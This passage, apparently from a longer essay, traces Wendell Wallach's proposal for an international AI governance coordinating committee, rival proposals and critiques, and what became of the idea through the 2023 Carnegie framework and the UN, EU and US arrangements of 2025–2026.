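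He argues that nobody can reliably identify in advance which technologies to slow down, and that slowing them deprives people of the benefits. Societies mostly learn by trial and error. He would restrict a technology beforehand only where the harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic.

Thierer also has practical doubts about the committees. He asks how anyone would know which committee was the definitive one for a technology. He worries that a technology's loudest opponents might gain a veto over it, or that established companies might take over the committee. He also asks what the penalty for ignoring a guideline would be, when developers can move to a more permissive country. Even so, he would not oppose the committees, and he prefers Wallach's soft law to traditional regulation.

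Wallach and Thierer are closer on self-driving cars than their slogans make them sound. Wallach would accept a system whose workings were unexplained if it saved lives overall, and Thierer relies on liability law to deal with the crashes. They differ more over systems whose harms build up slowly. Trial and error works when people notice the error in time to undo it, and in Wallach's example, social media, they did not.

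Thierer is right that Wallach gives no clear test for when to choose hard law over soft. Wallach's account of inflection points has a similar weakness. He advises policymakers to act once a technology's effects are visible and before it is entrenched, but gives them no way to measure either. A monitoring committee would still have to guess, though it might guess better than a legislature.

In a later study for the R Street Institute (2023), Thierer gives nongovernmental international bodies an important role in coordinating national AI policies and continuing discussion. This is close to what Wallach wanted, although the study is not an endorsement of his committee.

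### A rival international organisation

Others thought coordination was too modest a goal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that governments would set up. They feared that countries would adopt conflicting rules and then find them politically difficult to withdraw.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted the organisation to begin informally, with recommendations, guidelines and standards rather than binding powers. States would be reluctant to give up control over military AI, and nobody yet knew exactly what needed regulating. They expected that strong oversight and enforcement would probably become indispensable later, and pointed to the informal trade arrangements that gradually turned into the World Trade Organization.

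| | Wallach and Marchant's global committee | Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Part of the UN or a new non-governmental body | Intergovernmental organisation |
| Main purpose | Connect existing efforts and fill gaps | Build a common framework for national policies |
| First tools | Best practices, codes, indirect enforcement | Non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards |
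| Possible later role | Still a coordinator; others enforce | Binding rules and enforcement, if states agree |

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) classes the organisation as a centralised approach and the committee as a decentralised one. The two might be hard to tell apart for the first few years, since both would hold meetings and issue advice. After a serious accident, though, the organisation could in principle ask its members for binding powers, while the committee would have to persuade someone else to act.

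The organisation would find it harder than a committee to keep its members together. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that a single agency is unlikely to cope with AI's many different problems or with the UN's increasingly divided membership. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) considers some fragmentation inevitable and notes that the United States, the European Union and China have different approaches to the digital world. A committee can accommodate different national rules more easily than an organisation meant to unify them. But the committee would still need governments to share information with a body that includes their rivals.

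## What became of the proposal after 2018

When Wallach's term ended in 2018, no governance coordinating committee for AI existed, so he tried to create something similar. Over the next five years he organised an international congress, promoted a global network that came out of planning for the congress, and helped write recommendations for the UN. None of these appears to have led to a coordinating body with its own staff, money or authority. By 2026, other people had built institutions that do some of the work such a committee would have done.

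### The Forum's AI council

Wallach first joined another council at the Forum. The speaker biography for Wallach's talk *Beyond Principles and Policy Proposals* (2019) calls him a member of the Forum's "AI Council for the next two years", which suggests a term from 2019 to about 2021. VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches Global AI Council to address governance gaps* gives its full name as the Global AI Council. It was one of six new technology councils, separate from the Global Future Councils. Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes "A.I. Council"* (2019) reported on it around the January 2019 Davos meeting, and the Forum's list of press releases dates the inauguration of the six councils to 29 May.

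Microsoft president Brad Smith and Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google China, were the co-chairs. VentureBeat also lists IBM, the engineering association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute, and ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates.

The council's brief sounded a lot like the one Wallach had proposed for a coordinating committee. *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* (Johnson and Bowman, 2021) quotes the Forum's aim of addressing "governance gaps", which Wallach's committee would also have looked for. But according to The Block's *World Economic Forum launches 6 Global Councils*, the six councils were to guide the governance projects and pilots of the Forum's own technology centres, a narrower job than keeping track of everyone in the field. Two years after the launch, Johnson and Bowman still thought it too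 early to judge the councils' effect. No public account describes what Wallach did on this council.

### A congress without a vote

Wallach told the Future of Life Institute in 2019 that the congress grew out of his experience at Davos and elsewhere, where people valued the committee model but nobody took it up. By then he thought the need had grown, because so many organisations had started work on AI governance. He cited more than 53 lists of AI principles in 2019, and in 2021 he said that some counts exceeded 150. He said he did not mind which mechanism people chose, as long as others would trust it.

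Wallach and Jim Clark, the founder of the World Technology Network, were the main organisers of the International Congress for the Governance of AI. The Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, a New York non-profit where Wallach was a fellow, co-convened it. Accounts differ on when planning began. In *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), a Carnegie Council session transcript, Wallach says it began five years earlier, at about the time he joined the Forum's council. Clark dates their collaboration to 2018, and the congress's website, ICGAI, dates the planning to the same year. Wallach was probably counting from the idea and Clark from the first meetings.

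Small groups of experts were to pick the most promising mechanisms for governing AI internationally. The full congress would then debate them and vote to see whether there was overwhelming support for going ahead. Wallach expected something like his committee to be among the options. The organisers held workshops at Stanford and in London and Delhi, and GoodAI's *Report from the Expert Workshop on International Governance of AI* (2020) describes another in Brussels that February. ICGAI's listed advisers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons.

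The congress was due to open at Prague's National Museum on 16 April 2020. The organisers called it off six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic. They planned to hold it in May 2021 instead, but replaced it with two online sessions in March and April 2021. Participants in the first included the acting head of the UN technology envoy's office and a former president of Switzerland. Most of the second, transcribed in Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), was devoted to speakers for groups that governance bodies seldom consult, including workers, consumers, children and blind people.

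Neither session ended in a vote or decision. Wallach regretted that the participants could only give presentations, not work through the issues together. Clark called the effort "virtually all-volunteer", though it had help from the Carnegie Council and the city of Prague. A vote in Prague would have shown how much support a coordinating body had, and perhaps embarrassed some governments into responding, but it would not have settled who would pay for the body or why companies would listen to it.

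The session's co-chair, Nanjira Sambuli, introduced Hilary Sutcliffe as a former co-chair of Wallach's council, the Global Future Council on Technology, Values and Policy. If that is right, Sutcliffe may be the second co-chair whose name is missing from the Forum's public pages. But Sutcliffe also wrote the booklet of the later council on values, ethics and innovation, and Sambuli could easily have confused the two councils when making an introduction at an online event.

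### The Global Governance Network for AI

The congress's main proposal was a Global Governance Network for AI. According to Wallach, 20 to 25 experts drew it up at the Stanford workshop, including academics and people from governments, Microsoft and Google. They assumed that many bodies would share the governance of AI. The network would help those bodies cooperate and bring in people affected by AI systems who had little say over them. ICGAI describes the kind of mechanism its organisers wanted as a good-faith broker, probably without enforcement authority at first. This is nearly the same as the coordinating committee, under a different name.

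By 2021 the proposal's prospects depended largely on the UN. Wallach had advised the secretary-general's panel on digital cooperation, and he told the Future of Life Institute that the panel drew on his research, among other work, when it recommended a similar "network of networks". The secretary-general then proposed a multistakeholder advisory body on AI. In March 2021 Wallach asked whether that body would ever exist or be effective, and whether the world might also need a new organisation.

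He was right to doubt that it would happen quickly. In April he noted that few governments had endorsed the secretary-general's wider plan. Gill replied that no single entity could rule the digital world and that people should lower their hopes of a UN treaty on AI. Christina Colclough, who sat on the board of the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, reported resistance there to any joint regulation. The congress's organisers backed the UN plan, and their own initiative ended in 2021. The secretary-general appointed an advisory body in October 2023, but the separate network seems to have remained a proposal.

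### The 2023 recommendations

Wallach made his next attempt through the Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative, which he directed with Anja Kaspersen, a former UN disarmament official. In June 2023 the initiative and IEEE's standards association held expert workshops at UNESCO in Paris and the ITU in Geneva. The resulting document, Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), lists 24 participants, though taking part did not imply endorsing it. They include the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, and a "Nicolas Davis", probably the Nicholas Davis who wrote the Forum's book with Schwab.

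The framework has five parts:

- a neutral technical organisation to work out which laws, standards and practices have the widest acceptance
- a Global AI Observatory to report on AI systems as companies release them
- a body with limited powers to enforce global standards
- a set of methods for certifying that systems meet those standards
- free technical tools for audits and safety checks

The observatory was the most urgent part. It would publish an annual report and keep four registers, covering harmful incidents, new and expected applications, the testing and history of AI systems, and the origins of data, code and models. A ministry with no testing laboratory could look up how a system had performed in other countries before buying it. Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) set out the idea more fully in *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental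 Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which gives governments scientific assessments and leaves policy to them, but thought an AI observatory would have to work far faster.

Wallach had become more willing to use hard law. The committee he and Marchant proposed was to avoid regulation where possible, while the 2023 framework includes an enforcement body. Under the framework, companies are also welcome to offer technical help and suggestions, but they have no final say over norms or enforcement. *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, a companion paper by Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, argues that only the enforcement body needs a treaty. The three would prefer a treaty, but they think the other parts should start without one. They cite as precedent the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when the UN adopted it.

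Wallach and Kaspersen wrote in Carnegie Council's *Achieving an International Framework for the Governance of AI* (2023) that the rapid deployment of generative AI had created an "inflection point". Wallach had used the same term in Geneva six years earlier.

The initiative presented the recommendations to UN officials in July and sent them to the UN's technology envoy in September as part of Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023). The envoy by then was Gill, who had advised the congress. The Geneva Observer's *AI's Pugwash Moment* also discussed the observatory approvingly. But there is no record of anyone giving the observatory staff or a budget, and the framework does not specify how its bodies would stay neutral or settle political disputes.

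These 2023 papers are the latest detailed statement of Wallach's views that can be cited with confidence. He may well have commented since then on the 2025 and 2026 arrangements.

### The Forum as a place to shape governance

Wallach had promoted his model at the Forum for years, but some scholars doubt that such a venue should shape public rules at all. Johnson and Bowman, drawing on Harris Gleckman's book *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018), warn that such bodies raise problems of transparency, accountability and democratic legitimacy because they share power between governments and unelected organisations. They also expect large companies to prefer to work through venues like the Forum. The AI council, which had the president of Microsoft as a co-chair, is consistent with that expectation.

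The charge that the Forum favours wealthy countries is harder to substantiate. Johnson and Bowman complain that poorer countries have little voice, but they are referring to intergovernmental groups such as the OECD and the G20. Colombia had a minister on the AI council, though one minister does little to balance the influence of Microsoft, IBM and Tencent.

Richard Samans, a managing director of the Forum, defended the 2019 councils on grounds of speed. He told The Block that companies and governments "are not moving fast enough" to anticipate what society expects. In his view, the councils could help to maintain public trust and give both groups better evidence for their decisions. Johnson and Bowman supply the other half of the defence, which is that companies have expertise that governments need. For this reason they are fairly hopeful about multistakeholder bodies despite their warnings,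 and they name Wallach's congress as a promising example. (They are not entirely detached, since Bowman teaches at Marchant's law school.)

Their best precedent is a council that drug regulators from Japan, the United States and Europe set up with their pharmaceutical industries in 1990 to align testing requirements. Industry supplied much of the knowledge, but the regulators on the council could put the results into effect. The Forum brings together companies and ministers, but its councils have no comparable link to regulators' decisions. Companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but a much weaker reason to let them chair the discussion.

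Wallach came to share some of these doubts. In 2019 he listed the Forum among groups working on AI governance and said none of them included all the stakeholders. In 2021 he complained of "patronizing inclusivity", in which the powerful choose who speaks for everyone else, and pointed to proposals for groups to elect their own representatives. In their 2023 paper, Wallach and colleagues wrote that leading companies largely controlled the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, and that it had achieved little beyond verbal support for international governance. They did not extend this criticism to the Forum.

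### Arrangements in 2025 and 2026

The bodies closest to Wallach's model are at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who assess evidence about AI without prescribing policy, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others compare approaches. The panel does some of the monitoring that Wallach wanted, and the dialogue does some of the convening. Neither has the job of finding a problem that nobody is responsible for and pressing particular companies or agencies to take it on, which was the most distinctive part of the committee's work.

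The dialogue also has the inclusion problem that Wallach described in 2021. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), by two New York University researchers, argues that the UN must lead on AI governance and advises on how to make the process inclusive. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports a coalition's complaint that civil society and communities in the Global Majority (most of the world outside the rich West) remain underrepresented.

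The International AI Safety Report, which began with a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, overlaps with the proposed observatory. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as an IPCC-style evidence base backed by more than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies. The safety report collects research, whereas the observatory would also have kept running registers of incidents and systems. Bengio, who chairs the report, had advised the congress, and Gill was the UN's envoy. These links show that Wallach knew people who later became influential, but they are not evidence that he influenced what those people built, and the IPCC was an obvious model for anyone to copy.

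These bodies are still not coordinated. In July 2026, China and 28 other countries founded another one at a conference in Shanghai, according to Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (2026). Each new organisation strengthens Wallach's case for someone to connect them, but it also adds an institution that may resist coordination to protect its own authority.

The European Union has instead adopted binding law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Unlike a coordinating committee, the Commission can make a company hand over information. It can also evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies only to the European market, although Wallach and colleagues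 expected other countries to treat parts of it as de facto standards.

The United States has relied more on promises. In September 2026 six major AI companies agreed with the White House to accept outside safety assessments, without binding federal standards, according to the news digest Ethics.dev. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. The accord is soft law, as Wallach's codes would have been, but he wanted campaign groups, scientists and the public to help run the body that promoted the codes. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps enforce the accord as he and Marchant proposed for codes, but only if the companies' promises were specific enough for it to show that a company had broken them.
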